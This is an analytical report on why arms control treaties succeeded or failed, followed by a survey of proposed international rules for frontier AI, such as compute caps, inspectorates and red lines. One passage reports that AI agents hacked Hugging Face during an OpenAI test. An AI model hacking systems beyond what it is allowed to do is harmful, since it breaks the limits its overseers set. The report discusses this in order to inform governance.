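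The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. These missiles had more military uses than long-range ones, and officials on both sides feared that inspectors would learn about other weapons. The treaty therefore allowed highly intrusive inspections only until 2001 and relied on each side's intelligence services for the rest of the verification.

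The two countries first tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles, then extended them to the more important long-range missiles under the 1991 START treaty. Baker finds that every strong inspection system in nuclear arms control grew out of a weaker one. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and kept on-site inspections. According to NTI, successive treaties helped reduce the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. However, countries made some of these cuts voluntarily.

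### How the chemical industry came to accept inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states keep them. Battlefield use is fairly easy to observe, but production is not, partly because some ingredients also have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and is also a direct precursor of mustard gas.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the production and possession of chemical weapons. It lists the chemicals of most concern, and companies that handle more than set quantities of them must declare their plants and accept routine inspections. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not.

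In 1984 the United States proposed challenge inspections at any time and place, but its own armed forces and companies had secrets to protect. Britain tried out inspections at its military sites and helped develop a compromise called *managed access*. The host country may cover equipment, switch off computer screens and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. Inspectors may choose at random which rooms to enter. If the host keeps them out of an area, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in another way.

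Chemical companies helped shape these rules and took part in trial inspections. They did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. The treaty also restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it, so American companies that stood to lose sales pressed the US Senate to ratify. The chemical industry therefore had something to gain from the treaty as well as secrets to protect, whereas the American drug companies that opposed inspections for the BWC saw mostly drawbacks.

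The technology also made a ban on chemical weapons easier to verify. A chemical arsenal large enough to affect a war weighs many tonnes, so inspectors can look for large quantities of particular substances, whereas a state can regrow germs from a single vial. This difference may be what Vaynman and Volpe's two categories miss. Armies had also lost interest in poison gas. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making it and to destroy most of their stocks.

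The treaty's members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Syria joined in 2013 but then used chemical weapons again. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. Egel and Vaynman note that Syria's violations did not lead to many others.

Managed access has not been tested in the hardest case. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether a major power would let inspectors into a secret military site because a rival suspected a violation.

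### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyesight, and a Chinese state company was offering a blinding laser for sale. Sweden and the ICRC had been campaigning for a ban. In September 1995 the Pentagon renounced lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and the following month CCW members adopted a protocol against them by consensus. The US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser.

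The protocol has no inspectors, and it still lets armies use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, even if the lasers sometimes blind someone by accident.

No major power wanted blinding lasers enough to veto the 1995 treaty on them, so the consensus rule did not prevent it. The same rule later delayed a treaty on autonomous weapons.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

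CCW members disagreed about landmines, and in May 1996 they agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines, not to ban them. That October Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments that wanted a complete ban to come back to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997. Because the talks took place outside the CCW and allowed voting, no single state could block the text. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, and left when the other governments refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

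Norway and other governments repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Uppsala University, describes how the process differed from the CCW. States committed to the goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. The treaty followed in 2008.

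Parties to the mine ban treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The cluster munitions treaty has 112 parties, and Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed use of the weapons by any of them since they joined. According to DanChurchAid, 42 parties have destroyed the stocks they declared.

Neither treaty binds the United States, Russia or China, and states outside them still use the weapons. DanChurchAid lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users of cluster munitions in 2025 and the first half of 2026. The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, nearly 240 per cent more than the year before, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG (2026). Wan and colleagues believe the treaty has damaged the reputation of states that use cluster munitions, but any such damage has not stopped those states from using them.

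Some members have also changed their minds. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) traces how Russia's neighbours gradually joined the mine ban and began to reconsider after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice of withdrawal in 2025. Their withdrawals were due to take effect six months later, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Ukraine is trying to suspend its membership during the war, which Landmine Monitor (2025) says the treaty does not permit. In March 2025, Lithuania also became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty.

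These governments gave up mines when they thought a land war was unlikely, and wanted them back when they faced a large army that had never renounced mines. Voting and deadlines can produce a treaty without the major powers, but such a treaty does not protect its members from states that stay out.

### Does agreement depend more on the period than on the technology?

Wan and colleagues emphasise political timing. They sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by type of oversight. In some, an independent body checks compliance, while in others states report on themselves or can only consult one another, and nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. There were 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. They conclude that verification requires trust at a time when rivals are highly vulnerable to each other, and that this opportunity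 has passed.

The 40 per cent figure is less alarming than it looks, because states can watch some weapons, such as battleships, without a treaty. Wan and colleagues also include SALT among the agreements that built up independent inspection, although it relied on each side's own satellites. Their count leaves out failed negotiations, so it cannot show whether states in the 2000s tried and failed or hardly tried.

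Egel and Vaynman argue that arms control does not require good relations. SALT I came during détente, but the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty while relations were tense. In their view, rivals do not have to trust each other as long as each believes the other also benefits.

If the period decided everything, talks on different weapons should succeed or fail together. The table shows that they did not.

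| Years | Agreements | Failures in the same years |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–1968 | Outer Space Treaty, Non-Proliferation Treaty | Freeze on long-range missiles |
| 1972–1979 | SALT I, Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Limits on anti-satellite weapons |
| 1987–1993 | INF Treaty, START, Chemical Weapons Convention | Limits on anti-satellite weapons |
| 1995–2001 | Blinding laser protocol, mine ban | Inspections for the BWC |

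As the failed anti-satellite talks of the late 1980s show, a favourable period was not enough, and differences between the weapons probably mattered.

The period has more influence on whether treaties last. The United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty prohibited, and Russia denied it. American officials also objected that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. The United States left in August 2019, and the treaty ended. An inability to monitor compliance did not cause the collapse, since American intelligence services had detected what they considered a violation.

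New START ended in a similar way. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, "without verification", as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without any binding limits. Six days later Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

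States may have built fewer inspection systems after 2000 partly because they had already dealt with the easier weapons. But this does not explain why the United States and Russia did not replace their missile treaties, which they had decades of practice in checking. The disagreement is now about who should take part and which weapons to count. The United States wants a new treaty to cover China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. China refuses to join disarmament negotiations at this stage and says the two larger powers must make cuts first.

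On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three countries have had such a dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, but negotiations on a new treaty have not begun.

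## What blocked agreement, and which explanation fits the cases best?

The United States and Russia let New START expire despite years of practice in verifying it, so trouble with inspections cannot be the only obstacle to arms agreements. Seven obstacles recur across the four technologies. In the table, "strong" means an obstacle could probably prevent a binding limit by itself, "moderate" means it makes one harder to reach, and "weak" means it makes little difference. Nobody has negotiated limits on gain-of-function research, so the ratings in that column are estimates of how each obstacle would affect such talks, with the dispute over BWC inspections as a guide.

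| Obstacle | Space weapons | Cyber weapons | Autonomous weapons | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Strong. A satellite built to repair others or clear debris can also attack. | Strong. Programs leave nothing to count, and security testers use the same code as attackers. | Strong. A software setting may decide whether a drone asks permission to fire. | Strong. A forbidden experiment can look like ordinary virology. |
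| Disclosure | Strong. American officials feared inspections would expose other military and civilian work in space. | Strong. A rival that sees an exploit can protect itself against it. | Moderate. Turkey has already ruled out sharing source code, but nobody has proposed inspections. | Moderate. Biodefence programmes and drug companies have secrets, though Britain thought hosts could protect them. |
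| Disputed definitions | Moderate. The Russian–Chinese draft depends partly on a satellite's purpose, which outsiders cannot see. | Strong. Russia wants to include hostile information, which Western governments refuse. | Moderate. Experts agreed on a description in 2026 but still dispute what human control means. | Strong. The United States has redefined the research it wants to control several times. |
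| Expected military advantage | Strong. The United States wants interceptors in orbit, and its rivals want to threaten its satellites. | Strong. States use the same intrusions for spying and for preparing attacks. | Strong. A drone that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams it. | Weak. The expected benefits are mostly medical and scientific. |
| Unequal capabilities | Strong. A long test pause in 1979 could have left the United States without a proven weapon. | Moderate. The United States was ahead and expected to lose more from a limit. | Moderate. The states refusing a treaty are among the likeliest to build the weapons. | Weak. No state would fall behind a rival's army by stopping. |
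| Consensus rule | Moderate. It paralysed the Conference on Disarmament, but the superpowers also failed when they met alone. | Weak. Treaty talks never opened, so opponents had nothing to veto. | Strong. Most CCW members wanted negotiations, and two powers could refuse. | Weak. There have been no talks to block. |
| Firms or scientists | Weak. Governments made the main objections themselves. | Moderate. Security companies forced a rewrite of the 2013 export controls. | Weak. Companies played little visible part in the talks. | Strong. Many researchers oppose broad restrictions on their work. |

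The obstacles overlap, so counting the strong entries would be misleading. For example, China defines an unacceptable autonomous weapon so narrowly that armies could keep nearly everything they want, so the dispute over definitions is partly about military advantage. Detection is a strong obstacle for all four technologies, but it was also a serious obstacle for nuclear and chemical technology, and states accepted inspectors for both.

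### Is verification decisive?

Opponents of a binding agreement on autonomous weapons argued that existing humanitarian law was enough (Human Rights Watch, 2021), and they were still arguing this in 2026. If problems with verification had blocked agreement, the talks should at least have reached an argument about inspections, and they did not.

Governments that dislike a proposal usually mention verification readily, so their silence about checking a rival's software suggests they had other reasons for opposing an agreement. A defender of Coe and Vaynman's theory could reply that governments knew all along they could not check it and saw no point in discussing it. A government might also avoid complaining about verification because doing so invites others to offer inspections.

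States have also accepted limits without a formal verification system. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, list several such agreements, such as the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, the Geneva Protocol and the 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads. They think states still need some way to observe one another, which may be ordinary intelligence work.

The American view of the BWC shows that technology alone does not determine how much verification a government demands. In 1976 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency acknowledged that the treaty was difficult to verify, but judged it in the country's interest because the usefulness of biological weapons was "at best questionable". By 1984 Vice-President George Bush was citing reported violations and complaining that the treaty had no effective verification. The text had not changed, but American officials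 had become more worried about what the Soviet Union was doing, so they wanted more proof of compliance.

### Is "unverifiable" a reason or a pretext?

Both assessments of the BWC appear in Allan Krass's 1985 SIPRI chapter, *The politics of verification*. He argues that the official records of arms talks make verification look like the main obstacle, but don't show how often governments used the issue to avoid limits they did not want.

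One of his examples concerns missiles with several warheads that can each hit a different target. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator at SALT I, wrote that President Nixon told him to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning them. Smith thought Nixon "must have known" the condition had little or no chance of acceptance.

A more elaborate case dates from 1955. Western governments had insisted for years that inspection begin early in any disarmament plan, while the Soviet Union had wanted disarmament first. On 10 May the Soviet Union offered to accept control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields during the first stage. The American delegate welcomed the reversal but said it fell short of minimum safety requirements. The United States then broke off the talks and later withdrew its earlier positions. In July President Eisenhower instead proposed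 "Open Skies", under which each country's aircraft could photograph the other's territory.

The Soviet Union rejected Open Skies as espionage, and its fear was reasonable. American bombers could already have attacked Soviet nuclear forces, but their commanders lacked accurate target lists, which the flights would have supplied. The flights could therefore have reassured both sides that neither was preparing a surprise attack, while also helping the United States plan one.

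The opposing view is that governments have been too relaxed about cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* cites a Soviet missile and radar station that broke existing agreements, and notes that detecting a violation does not guarantee a swift response. This is a weakness in any treaty, but it concerns enforcement, and better inspections would not fix it.

Verification can be both a real obstacle to agreement and a pretext for opposing it. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, concludes that designing inspections acceptable to two rivals is already difficult, and that opponents of a limit deliberately make it harder. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks at home can block a treaty only because the inspections that would satisfy them would reveal too much. That may be true of hawks who fear cheating, but no inspection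 will satisfy those who oppose a limit because they want the weapon.

Negotiations on nuclear tests are the best case for separating the two motives, because the technical problem shrank over time. Around 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over how many suspicious tremors foreign inspectors could investigate each year. The Americans came down from 20 visits to seven, with a secret fallback of six, while the Soviets would accept three. Some American experts thought three would be enough to deter cheating. According to the SIPRI chapter, the two governments were further apart than these numbers suggest, but the United States called the figure a technical question throughout.

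Seismology then improved. By the 1980s, according to Gallagher, the Reagan administration had announced that a complete test ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified. Verification was no longer the deciding objection, at least for that administration. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) covers the talks of 1982 to 1990 on verifying two more limited test treaties, which both countries were already observing. The talks produced useful new procedures and changed opinions about Soviet compliance, but they also showed how people could misuse technical arguments for political ends.

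An objection is more likely to be a real reason than a pretext if officials also raised it in private and dropped it once someone solved the problem. American officials did express doubts about an anti-satellite ban in private in 1977. The Reagan administration's later claim that such a ban was unverifiable is more doubtful as a reason, because an analysis quoted in the SIPRI chapter found that many of the officials who made it opposed "the very concept" of an agreement.

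Governments that propose treaties can be insincere too, and have often made offers they expected the other side to refuse, a practice one historian called "onus-shifting". A draft treaty on space weapons that postpones verification and does not restrict its sponsor's ground-based missiles raises the same doubts about sincerity as a demand for impossible inspections.

### Is the consensus rule decisive?

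The autonomous weapons talks are the strongest evidence that requiring consensus is an obstacle to agreement. By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations, 70 of them voting members of the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) stated that no part of the text had consensus until the whole text did, so opponents could still remove a passage that delegates had provisionally accepted. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) had already predicted that this procedure would weaken the draft.

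But powers that lose a vote can stay outside the treaty, as the United States, Russia and China did when other states banned landmines. The rule also cannot explain the superpower talks of 1978 and 1979, because two governments negotiating alone always need each other's consent.

The rule matters most for states that dislike a treaty but would dislike being left out even more, because the threat of a vote gives them a reason to bargain. This probably helped the cybercrime convention, whose Western critics stayed in the talks and got much of what they feared removed. A vote would be unlikely to persuade Russia or the United States to give up autonomous weapons, but it could let other states adopt a treaty without them.

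### Is military advantage decisive?

Scharre and Lamberth cite two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who separately studied why some weapons are easier to restrict than others. Both concluded that a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important factor. This fits autonomous and cyber weapons well but is harder to reconcile with the limits on long-range missiles, which were among the most valuable weapons either superpower had.

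By 1972, however, American and Soviet forces were roughly equal, so neither side gave up an advantage by accepting a cap, and both avoided having to match further increases. The freeze proposed in 1964 would have hurt the Soviet Union much more than the United States. Expected advantage therefore seems to block an agreement mainly when one side believes the limit would hurt it more than its rival.

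A government may even sign a treaty to gain an advantage, and rivals can sign the same text while expecting different benefits from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims: to disarm, to make the military balance more stable, and to keep dangerous rivals weaker. The United States and Britain pursued the third when they held Japan to six-tenths of their own naval strength. The Nixon administration pursued all three when it negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and this helped to win over people who disagreed about what arms control was for.

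States have also given up weapons that still have some military use. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the mere threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to wear masks, which slow them down and make it harder to aim. If usefulness were all that mattered, far more armies would use chemical weapons. Fear of retaliation and disgust at the injuries also discourage their use.

Military advantage explains almost nothing about gain-of-function research. Governments could restrict it without weakening their armies, and they still have not negotiated.

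### Is distrust decisive, and does arms control fail when it is needed?

Arms control agreements are by nature "permeated with distrust" (Chayes 2021, *Arms Control and Verification*). A state that completely trusted its neighbour would not need one. Distrust makes states demand more checking, which makes some agreements impossible, but the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties throughout the Cold War despite deep mutual distrust.

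Some sceptics draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same starting point. The strategist Colin Gray argued in his 1992 book *House of Cards* that the more motivated states are to fight one another, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. He called this the arms control paradox. States can easily agree only when they are friendly and have no need to, so enemies cannot get the meaningful agreement they need.

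In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, applies the paradox to the present. He writes that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, whereas Russia and China want to replace it and are building up their forces to do so. He argues that they will not bargain away the forces they need for their main goal. He favours keeping lines of communication open but warns against turning discussions into negotiations.

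Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, blames mistaken American beliefs, including that negotiating improves relations, that American restraint leads others to hold back, and that other states will keep their promises. She and Trachtenberg both point out that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its nuclear forces after signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which American officials had expected to discourage this. Dodge adds that the United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002, around the same time as the Moscow Treaty, which reduced American and Russian forces.

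This history is evidence against the hope that restraint in one kind of weapon will automatically spread to others. It is weaker evidence that limits fail, because SALT I capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Much of the Soviet expansion was therefore legal. In the same talks, the United States had offered to ban multiple warheads only on a condition that the Soviet Union found unacceptable.

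The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is better evidence for the sceptics than either of these examples, because it was an enormous violation of a treaty that Western governments kept. But Nixon had already decided to destroy the American arsenal, so the treaty was not the reason the United States gave it up.

Critics answer that rivals have reached agreements even when relations were bad and despite cheating. Egel and Vaynman note that the United States began negotiating the treaties on intermediate-range and long-range missiles while Soviet violations of earlier agreements were still unresolved. Bauer accepts that the record is mixed but still considers arms control useful, partly because it now includes softer measures such as exchanging information.

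Gray's paradox also cannot explain why the superpowers agreed on missiles in the late 1980s but not on anti-satellite weapons. A sceptic can say that relations had improved by then, and Keith Payne argues in his foreword to Dodge's study that arms control can progress once hostilities ease. But if every successful treaty is taken as proof that relations had improved enough, no treaty could count as evidence against the theory.

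The sceptics have a stronger case about which weapons states agree to limit. Enemies are least likely to limit the weapons they most expect to use against each other, and current Russian and American policies on autonomous weapons are consistent with this.

### An explanation with two conditions

None of the four explanations covers all the cases, but two work well together. The main powers have to want the limit, given what each would lose by it, and they need a way to check compliance without revealing too much. Gallagher reaches a similar conclusion about nuclear tests. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that asking how governments would enforce a deal makes sense only once they are open to one in principle.

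The autonomous weapons talks failed because at least one major power was unwilling to accept limits. For cyber weapons, both willingness and a means of verification are missing. In 1978 and 1979, the superpowers wanted some limit on anti-satellite weapons but disagreed about its terms and could not verify a full ban. Today the United States would have to give up interceptors in orbit before verification mattered. Unwillingness by at least one major power therefore explains more of the failures than difficulty with verification does, while verification better explains the form of the agreements that succeeded. The consensus rule determines how early an unwilling state can stop the process. Distrust makes both willingness and verification harder to achieve.

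Gain-of-function research fits less well, because a lack of interest in international rules explains more there than any conflict between rivals.

An explanation with two conditions can fit more cases than one with a single condition, partly because it is more flexible. Refusal alone also does not show that a government was unwilling to agree, and private records can guard against assuming that it does. Historians have such records for the interwar conferences and the early talks on space, but not yet for the recent talks on cyber and autonomous weapons, where judgements about motive rest mostly on public statements and leaks.

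### Which obstacles could shrink?

Detection is the most technical of the seven obstacles. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (2018) describes how satellites and seismograph networks made much of the intrusion proposed in the Baruch Plan unnecessary. A network of sensors outside North Korea can now detect its nuclear tests. The article expresses hope for similar progress on cyber weapons, but the comparison gives limited encouragement because copying a program produces no seismic signal like that of an underground explosion.

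Negotiators can also choose a rule that is easier to check. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) describes a proposal that the United States, Russia and China keep their satellites at least 700 kilometres from one another's high-altitude satellites. Other states could watch for violations without knowing what a satellite was built to do. Péczeli considers cyber weapons and AI mostly unsuitable for formal treaties, because they are dual-use and hard to verify, and because political support is lacking. She recommends informal commitments instead, such as a promise not to hack into nuclear command systems, backed by the threat of a response in kind.

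How much an inspection reveals depends partly on technology. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. According to Coe and Vaynman, American negotiators later devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The sensor would have achieved little if Soviet leaders had not also changed their minds about what they needed to hide, after concluding that their generals were mainly protecting waste and incompetence.

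Definitions are similar. Experts can write clearer ones, but they cannot settle a dispute in which each government wants its own weapons left out.

Expected advantage and unequal capabilities are political obstacles, though technology affects both. The weaker side can catch up, as the Soviet Union did in missiles, but waiting for that means going through an arms race. Governments can also trade limits on different weapons. Egel and Vaynman urge the United States to consider unequal terms and to stop ruling out limits on missile defence, since a rival has little reason to accept limits if the United States offers none that it values.

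Resistance from firms and scientists is political too, but negotiators have more ways to reduce it, such as exempting ordinary research or protecting trade secrets. The consensus rule is formally the easiest of the seven to change, because willing states can move to a forum that decides by vote. But the move would not bring in the countries that own most of the weapons.

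## What international rules for frontier AI have been proposed, and where do governments stand?

Governments have not begun to negotiate a treaty on frontier AI, so nobody has had to block one, whereas Russia and the United States have had to resist treaties on weapons they wanted. As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits how capable an AI model may become or how much computing power a developer may use to train it. Researchers and campaigners have drafted such limits, some of them as complete treaties, but governments have so far agreed to much less.

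### A binding convention with large exceptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they must prevent people from using AI to undermine the independence of courts.

The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The European Commission (2025) listed these exclusions when it proposed that the EU join, and added that national security activities must still respect international human rights law.

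For frontier AI, the research exclusion may matter more than the security exclusion. A company could train a model of any size, and the convention would not apply until the company released the model or ran tests that threatened people's rights. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, as calling the principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she seriously questioned whether anyone could enforce them. Her criticism is fair, but the drafters set out to write a human rights treaty, not to limit dangerous models.

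The convention is not yet in force. In October 2026 *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, but only the EU had ratified. Five signatories must ratify the convention before it can take effect, including three Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed, while China and India have not.

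### Four summits and a UN panel

Governments have also signed a voluntary declaration at each of four AI summits.

| Summit | What governments signed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | No government that attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risks | China, which attended |
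| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, supported inclusive and sustainable AI | United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, supported wider access to AI and voluntary cooperation | None of the main AI powers |

Britain said the Paris declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. US Vice-President JD Vance warned at the Paris summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. A year later, the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, although its delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the summit there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. It could do both because the declaration imposed no obligations. The Seoul promise came closest to a limit, because a shared threshold could later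 have become a rule. China did not sign it.

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who assess the evidence but do not recommend policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and it cannot adopt binding rules. Both deal only with non-military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (July 2026) describes the United States and China as moving further apart.

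On 21 September 2026 the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". That summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, then asked governments to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, but did not specify what the framework would forbid.

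### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They thereby rejected one use of AI, though neither country was known to want it.

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. China calls it the AI Dialogue, and the United States calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Donald Trump prefers that term for all AI. The name does not mean the talks are about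 limiting superintelligence in the usual sense of AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such working groups could keep problems from escalating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, announced that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI.

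AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing this understanding in two ways. In one version, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The second version is much weaker, because a general who orders an offensive would satisfy it even if drones then chose every target. It would therefore not settle the dispute over human control that divided the autonomous weapons talks. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

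In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department also tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

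### A cap on training compute

Many of the detailed proposals would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In 2023, Miotti and Wasil proposed a treaty with a global compute cap and left its members to negotiate an agency to enforce it.

A more complete draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. The institute is an American research group that thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. The United States and China would lead a coalition under these main rules:

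- Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.
- Owners would have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared facility that is open to monitoring.
- Members would outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- Members could respond to dangerous AI development anywhere with measures ranging from trade sanctions to military operations.

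The compute ceiling is very low. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on anything like the current scale. The ceiling is this low because one that looked safe at first might not stay safe as better training methods get more capability out of the same compute.

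The chip rule helps enforce the ceiling. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running constantly at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone who wanted to exceed the ceiling sooner would need a larger cluster, which the draft would require them to declare.

The clause on military operations would probably be the hardest for governments to accept. If Scher and colleagues are right that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people worldwide, a treaty that one determined state could ignore would be of little use. A government that doubts their claim would consider war over a data centre the greater danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet.

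### A halt, an inspectorate and red lines

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The statement, at about thirty words, was short enough to attract people who agree on little else, but it did not specify who would enforce the ban or how anyone would know that a project was close to developing superintelligence.

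By September 2026, FLI's proposals were more specific. Its president, Aguirre, asked every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt the most dangerous work, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Countries would ban companies that did not comply from their markets. The plan needs no treaty, and a large market such as the EU could start alone. But it would put little pressure on a Chinese company that sells mainly at home or on a laboratory working for the American military.

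Other proposals begin with an institution. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI suggested that the largest AI projects would eventually need an international inspectorate similar to the IAEA. Altman made the comparison again in New Delhi in February 2026. But the IAEA enforces promises that states have already made in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and related agreements. An AI agency would first need similar promises from governments, which have not made any.

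Trager and colleagues proposed a more developed design in 2023, modelled partly on the bodies that oversee civil aviation and shipping. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, by checking whether each country regulates its developers properly. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also stop selling them chips. This would give countries a commercial reason to join. The system would need the largest economies as members, since they would bear most of the cost of refusing one another's goods.

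Red lines are bans on particular uses of AI or on particular things AI systems might do. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on several. They wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026 and enforce them strongly. It gave examples but left governments to choose the limits. As of December 2026, they have not agreed on a list.

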